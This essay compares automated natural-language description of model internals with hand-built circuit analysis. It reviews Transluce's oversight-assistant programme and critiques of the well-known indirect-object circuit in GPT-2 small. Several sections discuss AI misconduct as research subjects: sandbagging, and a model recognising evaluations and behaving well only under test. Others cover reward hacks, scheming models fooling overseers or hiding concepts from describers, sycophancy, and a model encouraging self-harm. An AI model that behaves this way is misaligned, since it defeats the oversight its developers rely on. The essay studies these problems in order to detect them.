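# Automated Natural-Language Description versus Hand-Built Circuits in AI Interpretability

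## What the two approaches produce and who pursues them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, while most other testing looks only at what comes out. It is needed because engineers design a training procedure that sets billions of numbers nobody chose one by one. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the result an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

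Two ways of closing that gap compete for researchers' time. In one, researchers analyze a single computation by hand until they can draw it as a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. In the other, they train AI systems to describe a model's internals in plain language, hoping that understanding will grow with computing power and data. The model under study is the *subject model*, and a model that describes its internals is a *describer*.

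### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To continue the text "Paris is the capital of", a transformer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at one layer and one token are an *activation*. In Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the activation at "Paris" after the tenth layer is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

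The layers pass information through the *residual stream*, a vector at each token that is updated layer by layer. Every layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each of which reads the stream and adds its output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can measure how much each component added to it. On the example prompt, the stream at the last token initially holds little more than the word "of", and by the final layer it holds enough information for the model to output "France".

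An *attention head* is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block. It moves information between tokens by computing a weight for each token so far and copying over a transformed version of the tokens it weights heavily. At "of", for example, one head might put most of its weight on "Paris" and copy over information about the city. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's size. Each entry between the two matrices is a *neuron*, and its output is a single number, which might be high on French place names and close to zero elsewhere.

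Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label even though they are the obvious candidates. A neuron that fires on French cities may also fire on cooking instructions. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. It has nonetheless led researchers to focus on *features*, directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept each. If there is a "France" direction, the activations at "Paris", "Lyon" and "Macron" should all point partly along it.

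A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a common tool for finding features, is a separate network that learns to represent an activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the activation from that list. Given the activation at "Paris", an SAE might return a few dozen active features out of tens of thousands, perhaps including one for European capitals. It returns them as numbers, so a person or a describer still has to work out what each one means. An SAE can rebuild activations well without explaining much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats SAE features as candidates that still need causal tests.

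A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they chose in advance. A probe trained on the activations for enough city names, each labeled "in Europe" or "not in Europe", may learn to separate Paris from Lima. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the subject model uses it.

To settle that, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. *Ablation* disables a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many other texts. If averaging out one attention head makes "France" much less likely, the model was relying on that head. Arora and colleagues mostly use the average, since zeros can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. *Activation patching* swaps activations between texts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as the causal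 tool behind most methods for finding circuits. A researcher runs the model three times, first on "Paris is the capital of", then on "Rome is the capital of", and then on the Rome text again with the activation at "Rome" overwritten by the one from "Paris". If the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", that activation carried the identity of the city. A finer version, path patching, isolates a particular route between components.

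### One prompt, two kinds of result

A circuit for "Paris is the capital of" would be a diagram with heads, MLPs, neurons or features as boxes and arrows showing which influence which. In one possible circuit, early MLPs add facts about the city to the residual stream at "Paris". In later layers, some heads at the last token attend to "Paris" and copy over several of those facts, while other heads attend to "capital of" and raise the scores of all country names. These contributions add up, and "France" scores highest because it is the only candidate whose score both groups of heads raise.

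That diagram is an illustration, though its parts come from real models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found these subject and relation heads using prompts that ask for a fact, including ones of the form "is in the country of", along with mixed heads that do both jobs. Each mechanism also promoted some wrong answers, and none did as well alone as all of them did together. For the reverse prompt, "The capital of France is", *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) lists sixteen components: nine MLPs that build up the representation at "France", and seven attention heads between layers 14 and 21 that attend to that token and promote "Paris". A hand-built circuit can be even more specific. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies one head, number 8 in layer 9, that turns country names into capitals.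 It still produces some correct capitals when the researchers give it only the country's initial embedding, and it stays inactive on other tasks.

A description is a phrase or a few sentences. The standard way to describe a neuron is to collect the text snippets on which its output is highest, show them to a language model, and have it write down what they share. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of such methods, gives the example of a neuron labeled "Personal experiences or opinions", whose top snippets include one about childhood memories and one about a rewarding career. On the Paris prompt, a describer might label one neuron "names of French cities". A describer that works on a whole activation might write that, at "of", the text is about to name a country, probably France.

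The circuit explains how the model gets to "France" on this prompt, or on a family of similar prompts, but not what else the same components do. The neuron's label is a claim about every text the model could process, but it doesn't describe the steps that lead to an answer. A neuron can respond to French cities without affecting the answer "France", and researchers would have to ablate it to find out whether it does.

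The two approaches also overlap in what they produce, because people can't understand a circuit diagram until someone labels its components. In the best-known circuit for a language model, the researchers wrote labels such as "name mover heads". Feldhus and Kopf therefore list that circuit as an example of human-written description. They consider the automatic description of whole circuits an open problem.

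### Who does the work

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of training models to write the descriptions. In October 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, launched the nonprofit lab Transluce, with Steinhardt as chief executive and Schwettmann as chief scientist. In their founders' letter, they complain that current methods "rely on significant manual labor from human researchers". They propose training AI agents to understand a model's training data, internal representations and behaviour, explain them to people, and respond to feedback.

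In the letter, the founders call for such tools to be open as well as scalable. Companies that build AI have a commercial interest in how their own products are judged, so the founders want outsiders to be able to inspect and improve the tools. They planned to use the tools publicly on open-weight models first, then take them to AI companies and governments. Three tools came out with the letter: a pipeline that writes descriptions of neurons, an interface for inspecting and steering those neurons, and an agent that searches for prompts that bring out a given behaviour.

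Steinhardt has a small story about why any of this is useful. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship, he recalls asking a model about himself and getting the reply that it knew nothing. Inside the model, the representation of UC Berkeley, where he works, was active. A plain-language readout of the internals would have exposed the mismatch, and nobody would have needed a circuit to see it. (Why the model held the information back is another matter, and there a circuit might help.)

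Transluce gets part of its funding from employees of the companies whose models it studies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money that year from AI developers as organisations.

Transluce and the circuit researchers overlap. Steinhardt co-authored two well-known circuit studies done by hand, one on how the language model GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence and one on how a tiny transformer does modular addition. Transluce now publishes on circuits too. Both founders co-authored the paper by Arora and colleagues, which traces circuits automatically through a model's own neurons.

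Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into components and describe how these interact, but it has also shifted its priorities. Over the past year it has moved a good deal of its effort to work that could help with safety now or within about eighteen months, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team page puts methods for understanding models "in plain language" near the top. Google DeepMind's team had announced its own turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team has adopted Steinhardt's programme wholesale. Both now choose problems by their practical use, and Steinhardt argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that this pragmatism underrates how much of a network's work consists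 of simple parts in combination. The teams and Steinhardt disagree mostly about where additional researchers and computing time should go.

### A bet, and three tests of it

That makes the choice a research bet, because a lab commits people and compute before the evidence is in. Transluce is fairly open about this. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a large model on a huge number of experiments on a subject model, until the trained model can answer questions such as when the subject underperforms on purpose. The plan depends on the hypothesis that any well-defined question of this sort can be reduced to predicting the outputs of Python programs that intervene on the subject model and measure it. Steinhardt works through several concrete cases where the reduction succeeds, which gives the hypothesis some support but is far from a trained assistant that gives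 good answers. He has therefore split the project into stages, like the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so that researchers can check at each stage whether the work is on track.

Circuit research also has uncertain benefits. Barez and colleagues note that it takes a lot of researcher time and is slow to iterate, and that most current methods find the computation behind one output token. The behaviours that worry people, such as deception, usually unfold over many tokens. Anyone who spends a year on a circuit is betting that the methods will eventually explain such behaviours, or that exact knowledge of a small piece is worth having anyway.

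Three tests help in judging the two approaches. One is *coverage*, which is how much of a model an approach accounts for. Steinhardt's *Oversight Assistants* (2026) counts 2.3 million neurons in Llama-3.1 70B. A person who labelled one a minute without stopping would need more than four years to finish, and would still not know how the neurons combine.

*Checking* concerns whether anyone can discover that an explanation is false. For the Paris circuit, a researcher can ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still outputs "France". For the label "names of French cities", a researcher can predict where the neuron will fire on new text and compare that with where it does. A looser statement, such as "the model suspects someone is testing it", is much harder to check because it leads to fewer specific predictions.

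*Dependence on the describer* is how far a result rests on trust in the model that wrote the description. A person tracing a circuit also makes mistakes, but a colleague can repeat the steps. A describer is itself a network that nobody fully understands, and Feldhus and Kopf note that its descriptions can change with the prompt and the choice of model. The most common automatic score has the same weakness. It uses another language model to predict a neuron's activity from the description, so a high score may partly reflect that model's skill at guessing. When a reader of *Oversight Assistants* raised a similar worry, Steinhardt answered that some gaming of the score was probably happening, but that the higher-scoring descriptions looked better when his team spot-checked them by hand.

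## The argument for training models to explain other models

Steinhardt makes this argument in two essays, the short *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* from December 2025 and a longer one from January 2026. He argues that people can't study AI models as fast as the models improve. He also argues that many questions about a model are hard to answer but have answers that are easy to check, which makes it possible to produce training data in bulk. A system that learns from this data can become better at explaining models than a general-purpose chatbot, and he expects more compute to then lead to more understanding.

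### Why human study falls behind

People still do most AI oversight. During training, human raters label a model's behaviour as good or bad, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and researchers look for further problems afterwards. Steinhardt expects this to become less effective as errors get harder to spot. In a recent example, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who monitors it by reading that reasoning sees less.

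Off-the-shelf chatbots can help, but Steinhardt thinks they won't be superhuman at oversight until general-purpose models are superhuman overall, and people need the oversight before then. So he wants specialised models that learn from data about other models. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, calls this one of Transluce's founding ideas. Specialised models would also suit Transluce's aim of outside scrutiny, because people without a frontier model could build them.

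Hardly anyone in the field would dispute that human study of models is slow. But this supports automating circuit analysis equally well, so the case for training models to explain other models has to rest on the other reasons in the argument.

### The recipe

Steinhardt calls the system he wants to train an oversight assistant. It is a describer with a wider brief, since it also answers questions about the subject model's behaviour and training data. For the part that deals with internals, he gives a recipe in three steps:

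1. Choose a task that a system can't do well without learning something important about the subject model's internals. It might have to predict the result of an intervention, or find neurons whose ablation turns a behaviour on or off.
2. Train an assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Build in a way for people to get at what the assistant has learned.

An assistant model might be given another model's activations on the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and trained to predict how the answer changes when researchers replace one attention head's output with its average. After enough examples, the assistant should contain a lot of information about what the heads do. But researchers also need to get that information out in a form they can understand, or they will just have a second network that they don't understand. Transluce's predictive concept decoder addresses this with a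 bottleneck. One network compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list.

Steinhardt therefore values sparse features for an unusual reason: people can inspect them. He cares less about whether they undo superposition. The bottleneck could therefore carry something other than a list, such as logical formulas, which would also show how concepts combine. Or researchers could reward the assistant directly when its output helps a person answer questions about the subject model more accurately.

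Steinhardt presumes that with enough data and a large enough model, the assistant would come to understand the subject model completely. Even if he's right, people would learn only what fits through the bottleneck. In the longer essay, he sensibly proposes testing what they learn by letting someone consult the assistant and then quizzing them about the subject model. A falling training loss is much easier to measure, but it can't replace testing people's understanding.

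### Which questions are easy to check

Steinhardt sorts oversight questions into what happened, what could have happened and why it happened. Each can concern a model's behaviour, its internal representations or its training data.

| | Behaviour | Representations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Summarize what an AI agent did over many sessions | Describe what makes a neuron fire | Find what a dataset contains on a topic |
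| What could have happened? | Find prompts that bring out harmful advice | Find inputs that activate a given feature | Find fine-tuning data that would cause an odd behaviour |
| Why did it happen? | Change parts of a prompt to see which ones mattered | Trace which features caused an output | Trace which training examples caused a behaviour |

The argument best fits questions about what could have happened. Finding a prompt that makes a model encourage self-harm is difficult because developers train models hard against it, but confirming that a prompt does so only requires reading the response. Schwettmann describes a case in which one of Transluce's search agents played an anxious, depressed user, and the open model Qwen told that user to self-harm. However, failing to find such a prompt does not show that the model would never encourage self-harm.

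A neuron's description is easy to test on new text. A summary is harder to test because it can be accurate and still leave out the one thing that mattered. Steinhardt proposes comparing it with a rival summary that would make the omission obvious, but this requires a person or model to have noticed what was missing.

Claims about why something happened need to be tested with experiments. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt asks whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes down or has already chosen its answer. Researchers can test this by replacing the reasoning with a different chain that points to another answer. If the model keeps its original answer, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. The test is easy to run, but it is hard to find replacement reasoning that the model might plausibly have written, and Steinhardt gives that task to the assistant.

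### Turning a question into a program

The same essay shows how checks become training data. Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model *sandbags*, or underperforms on purpose. Steinhardt writes a short program that takes a description of a type of task. A language model writes 20 tasks of that type, and the subject model does each one twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. Another language model grades every reply from 0 to 10. The program then records whether the average grade was more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

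Researchers would run many such programs on many inputs and save the results. In the saved record the result comes before the task description, so an assistant that learns to predict the next piece of text has to work backwards from effect to cause. In effect it estimates

P(task type | gap > 1.5),

and sampling from that distribution gives likely situations in which the model sandbags. Steinhardt wants about 100,000 programs, drawn from experiments in published papers, with roughly 10,000 inputs each. That makes around a trillion tokens.

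Very rare behaviours need an extra stage of training, in which the assistant proposes a distribution q over prompts x and responses y and earns the reward

E_q[log p₀(x) + log p_S(y|x) − log q(x,y) + λ·J(x,y)].

The first term rewards natural prompts, and the second rewards responses that the subject model S is likely to give. The −log q term rewards variety. J is a judge's verdict on whether the behaviour occurred, weighted by λ. Because of the second term, an assistant gains little by inventing a shocking response that S would almost never produce.

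Steinhardt says that training data of this kind can never be "wrong", because it comes from running code. That is true of the program's output, but the program may not measure sandbagging. A subject model that recognizes the tasks as tests even without the label could do badly both with and without it, and so show no gap. The grader can also make mistakes. Steinhardt plans to have people rate whether programs match the questions behind them, and he acknowledges that an unnatural mix of inputs would distort the assistant's answers. People therefore still have to judge how each question is defined, but not each answer. This saves a great deal of labour because one definition can serve thousands of answers, but a bad definition makes all of those answers unreliable.

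### Questions nobody can check, and models that fight back

On the forum LessWrong, a reader sympathetic to the programme asked Steinhardt about tasks whose results are hard to check. One example was spotting a *reward hack* (a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended) that is subtle enough to fool expert coders. Another was spotting a model that quietly underperforms on safety research. Steinhardt replied that such properties should break down into simpler concepts that people can verify, and that a good enough assistant would understand both the concepts and how they combine.

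This may work in some cases, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, raises a good objection. Deception lies in how a model's components interact, so splitting the model into simple pieces helps only if the pieces can't also work together towards a bad outcome. An assistant might correctly find concepts for "grader" and "test file" in a coding model, but someone would still have to check the claim that the model is using them to deceive the grader, which was the hard claim to check in the first place.

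The reader also asked whether developers could train against what an overseer finds. If they penalize a model whenever a describer reports an unwanted concept, the model may keep the behaviour and lose only the trace the describer can read. Using the describer only for audits is safer but less useful. Steinhardt agreed with most of this. He doubted that rewarding and punishing outputs is the right way to align models in the long run, comparing it to electroshock therapy, and would rather learn how training data leads to behaviour. That is a reasonable research goal, but it leaves open what developers should do in the meantime with a model that has a bad concept in it.

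Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate approach in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using a lie detector to flag suspicious responses during data labelling and send them to more expensive, trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The rate could easily have risen instead, since larger models might have been better at evading the detector. Still, 14% is far too high to rely on such a detector alone.

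The reader still worried that a subject model that actively schemes could learn, as it gets more capable, to fool even an overseer that is superhuman at grading. Steinhardt hopes that a powerful enough overseer would catch it. He is less worried about the overseer itself starting to behave strangely, because overseers can be much smaller than frontier models. That reassurance no longer holds up well, since the abstract of his September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, mentions assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Models of that size are also out of reach for many of the outsiders he hoped would do this work.

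### Does the bitter lesson count against interpretability?

The claim that understanding can grow with compute draws on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Steinhardt thinks this also applies to studying models. His main early evidence that specialised training can beat general ability is a neuron describer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which outperformed the much larger GPT-4. Transluce has since looked for scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources spent on training. Its *Research* page lists reports on two tasks, getting a model to output an exact string and predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Anyone can check the answers to both by running the model. These tasks are a fair test of the argument where it should be strongest, but they provide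 much less evidence about questions such as whether a model has a hidden goal.

Some sceptics take Sutton's argument further and conclude that interpretability as a whole won't lead to lasting improvements in AI. They argue that insights into a model lead to custom designs, and that scale eventually beats such designs. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, rejects the premise. His example is how transformers keep track of word order. The early method encoded each token's absolute position. Researchers analysed it by hand, found its limits, and replaced it with general methods that scaled well and helped make very long inputs possible. Simply scaling up the old method would not have been enough.

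Potts seems right about this, and his reply defends circuit research against the sweeping version of the argument. Steinhardt's version is narrower. He thinks trained systems will end up explaining models better than people do, whatever happens to the insights afterwards. The bitter lesson makes that plausible, but it gives no reason for the trained system to write sentences instead of drawing circuits.

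Potts is more critical of his own field on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuits played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing for now, and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

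### Judging methods by the task

A case of failing tests came soon afterwards, and it is the main example supporting the pragmatic approach of Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this while understanding very little else about the model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, on which the field had spent years, did no better.

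Nanda's team had learned a similar lesson. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now advise choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

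Steinhardt also wants measurable tasks, so the two sides are closer than they appear in their essays. But the pragmatic standard is a problem for a large trained describer, which has to beat a probe that someone can build in an afternoon. The describer may do better on open-ended questions, where nobody knows in advance what to probe for. Nanda and his colleagues found SAEs most useful in that situation. They also warn that a stand-in task can mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

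### The charge of reductionism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the circuit programme is based on a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he compares neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. A modern model takes up terabytes, and it probably wouldn't need to be so large if its behaviour could be explained in a paragraph that a person could understand. A short explanation can cover the general pattern, but it omits the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

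Hendrycks supports this with earlier results from the field. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and a slight change in the task's format made those components perform worse. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded to something else. Hendrycks would start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to amplify or suppress traits such as honesty.

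Potts answers such doubts by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with far fewer advantages. The argument about compression is still serious, and it applies to descriptions too. The BERT neuron, for example, is a failure of description rather than circuit analysis. An assistant in Steinhardt's style is somewhat less vulnerable, because it answers one question at a time and never has to summarize the whole model in a paragraph. But it will probably also miss unusual cases if its training data contains few of them.

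### Full understanding, for people or for machines

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the ambition that Hendrycks wants to give up. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each printout gives the programmer a little information and may mislead. With a proper debugger, the programmer sees several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from today's, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working.

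Gao argues that full understanding can be measured even though nobody can define it exactly. One test replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from the explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Researchers could also apply this test to describers, and it is much stricter than asking whether their statements sound right. Another test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed circuit implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones, on which he sees progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison slightly favours his team, because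 they trained new models specifically to have simple circuits.

One commenter called full human understanding unattainable. To be certain of even one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn it, and nobody can hold that much detail in mind. Gao acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible. Another commenter thought the attempt worthwhile because deep understanding may hold up better when a model learns to hide things. Steinhardt proposes that the assistant understand the model completely and give people answers. Whether that is good enough depends on how far people can trust an answer whose full basis they can't inspect.

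ARC's explanations would be huge mathematical objects, not meant for people to read. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by Paul Christiano, who has returned to run the organisation, proposes finding mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves, using them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and training it to improve those predictions. If a chess program deliberately lost certain games, ARC's method could be used to estimate its chance of winning, and the estimate would drop in exactly those games. The method would never output the words "it isn't trying".

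A *mechanistic* estimate, in ARC's sense, never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The overview illustrates this by asking whether, among whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), those with an even number of prime factors outnumber the rest. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If 600 numbers in a sample of 1,000 score +1, the total is +200. Ordinary sampling divides this by 1,000 and gives 0.2. The mechanistic estimate starts from a general argument that the two kinds should balance, so it counts numbers outside the sample as zero. It divides the same total by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.0000002. If the general argument is wrong, the estimate can be badly off, but ARC hopes a better argument can always repair it.

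A describer that learns from sampled experiments relies on its knowledge generalizing to situations it hasn't sampled, an assumption ARC refuses to make. If a subject model behaves well in every experiment but badly in one rare situation, the describer has no data on the bad behaviour. ARC's method would avoid this problem if it worked, but so far it doesn't work on trained networks that matter. ARC can beat sampling on simple networks with random weights, but it can't fully explain even its own collection of tiny trained models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Christiano gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of succeeding in time.

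ARC also plans to watch models while they train, because studying only the finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this to a network. If it did, a describer with access only to the finished model's weights and activations would fail, and so would circuit researchers.

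## How circuits are reverse-engineered by hand

The best-known hand-built circuit explains how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the office, John handed a ring to". The correct completion, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the model's solution to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Other researchers have since found a good deal wrong with the circuit, which was possible only because the paper's claims were precise enough to test.

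### The task and path patching

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by its *logit difference*, the raw score it gives the right name minus the raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

A person could do the task in three steps: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does much the same thing. To show it, they had to measure how one head directly affects another part of the model. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate this, because a change to an early head also spreads through all the heads after it. Their solution, path patching, works like this:

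1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output from the copy and holding every other head at its original output. Record what the receiving component computes under these conditions.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only the receiving component to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

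A large fall means the head sends the receiver information needed for the task. The researchers started with the model's final output as the receiver and worked backwards.

### Twenty-six heads

Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the researchers called *name movers*, push the answer strongly towards "Mary". They give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated these heads attending fully to other names, the attended name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

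The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head uses a vector called a query to determine where it attends, so they patched paths into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that read information at the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. They then patched again and found the heads that detect the repetition.

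| Class | Heads | Where active | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John", which gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Last token | Pass on that signal, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
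| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Mostly stand in when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They guess that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. They also guess that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, but they tested neither idea.

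The circuit covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP running and found that the model can't do the task at all if they disable all the MLPs after the first layer. So the circuit explains how information about names travels between tokens, but leaves much of the other computation unexplained.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed three ways to check a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F is the average logit difference after mean ablation of everything outside the part being tested, with the ablation means taken over sentences that contain three unrelated names.

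*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so people call the circuit 87% faithful. But a simpler circuit with half the heads did about as well. Faithfulness is a weak test when a model has redundant components, because a circuit can omit them and still score highly.

*Completeness* deals with this by requiring the circuit and the model to behave similarly when researchers disable the same heads in both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. With 26 heads, there are about 67 million such sets, too many to try. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a set with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The researchers acknowledged that the circuit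 fails this hardest version of their test.

*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v after K clearly changes F. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference, so some heads contribute very little.

### How the circuit has held up

The 87% depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried other reasonable methods, such as cutting the connections between heads. Some gave scores above 100%, and others below zero. The method that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit did the task better than the model it was supposed to explain. Scores also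 varied widely from prompt to prompt, so even when the average was good, the circuit matched the model poorly on many prompts.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit failed three strict statistical tests. Its performance didn't match the full model's, the rest of the model still held information about the task, and removing about 20% of the circuit's connections had little effect. Still, the circuit was more faithful than random subnetworks containing as much as 90% of the model. It is clearly part of how GPT-2 small does the task, but its boundary is partly arbitrary.

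The size of a circuit also depends on the standard it has to meet. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automatic method needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used a much less demanding test. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, so that swapping in those heads' outputs from another sentence usually switches the model to that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed only two each. A circuit found in one model may therefore not hold even in a very similar one.

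Later evidence supports the three-step story less well than the list of heads. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" just before the part where John gives something away. Both names now appear twice, so dropping repeated names leaves no name to predict. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, and the circuit's logit difference was 1.29 times the model's. With a third "Mary", the ratio rose to 2.59.

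The circuit's success here came from the testing procedure. To isolate the circuit, researchers disable every path outside it. The only remaining paths into the repetition-detecting heads start at the second "John", so the circuit always identifies the name it should avoid. In the full model, the same heads also receive signals about the repeated "Mary" and do less well. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, plus some extra connections. Wang and colleagues had found the right components but described them with too simple an algorithm.

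The circuit is also poor at explaining the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that under mean ablation the circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the rest of the sentences the model gets wrong, the circuit gives the correct answer. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of all these sentences wrong, so this mismatch barely affects an overall average.

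Zhang and colleagues then got the circuit to reproduce many more of the model's errors by adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position that it had omitted. On new sentences, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When the researchers replaced that information with its equivalent for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Nothing in the original account suggests that the object matters. This is probably the most serious of the later findings, because people who study models for safety care most about failures.

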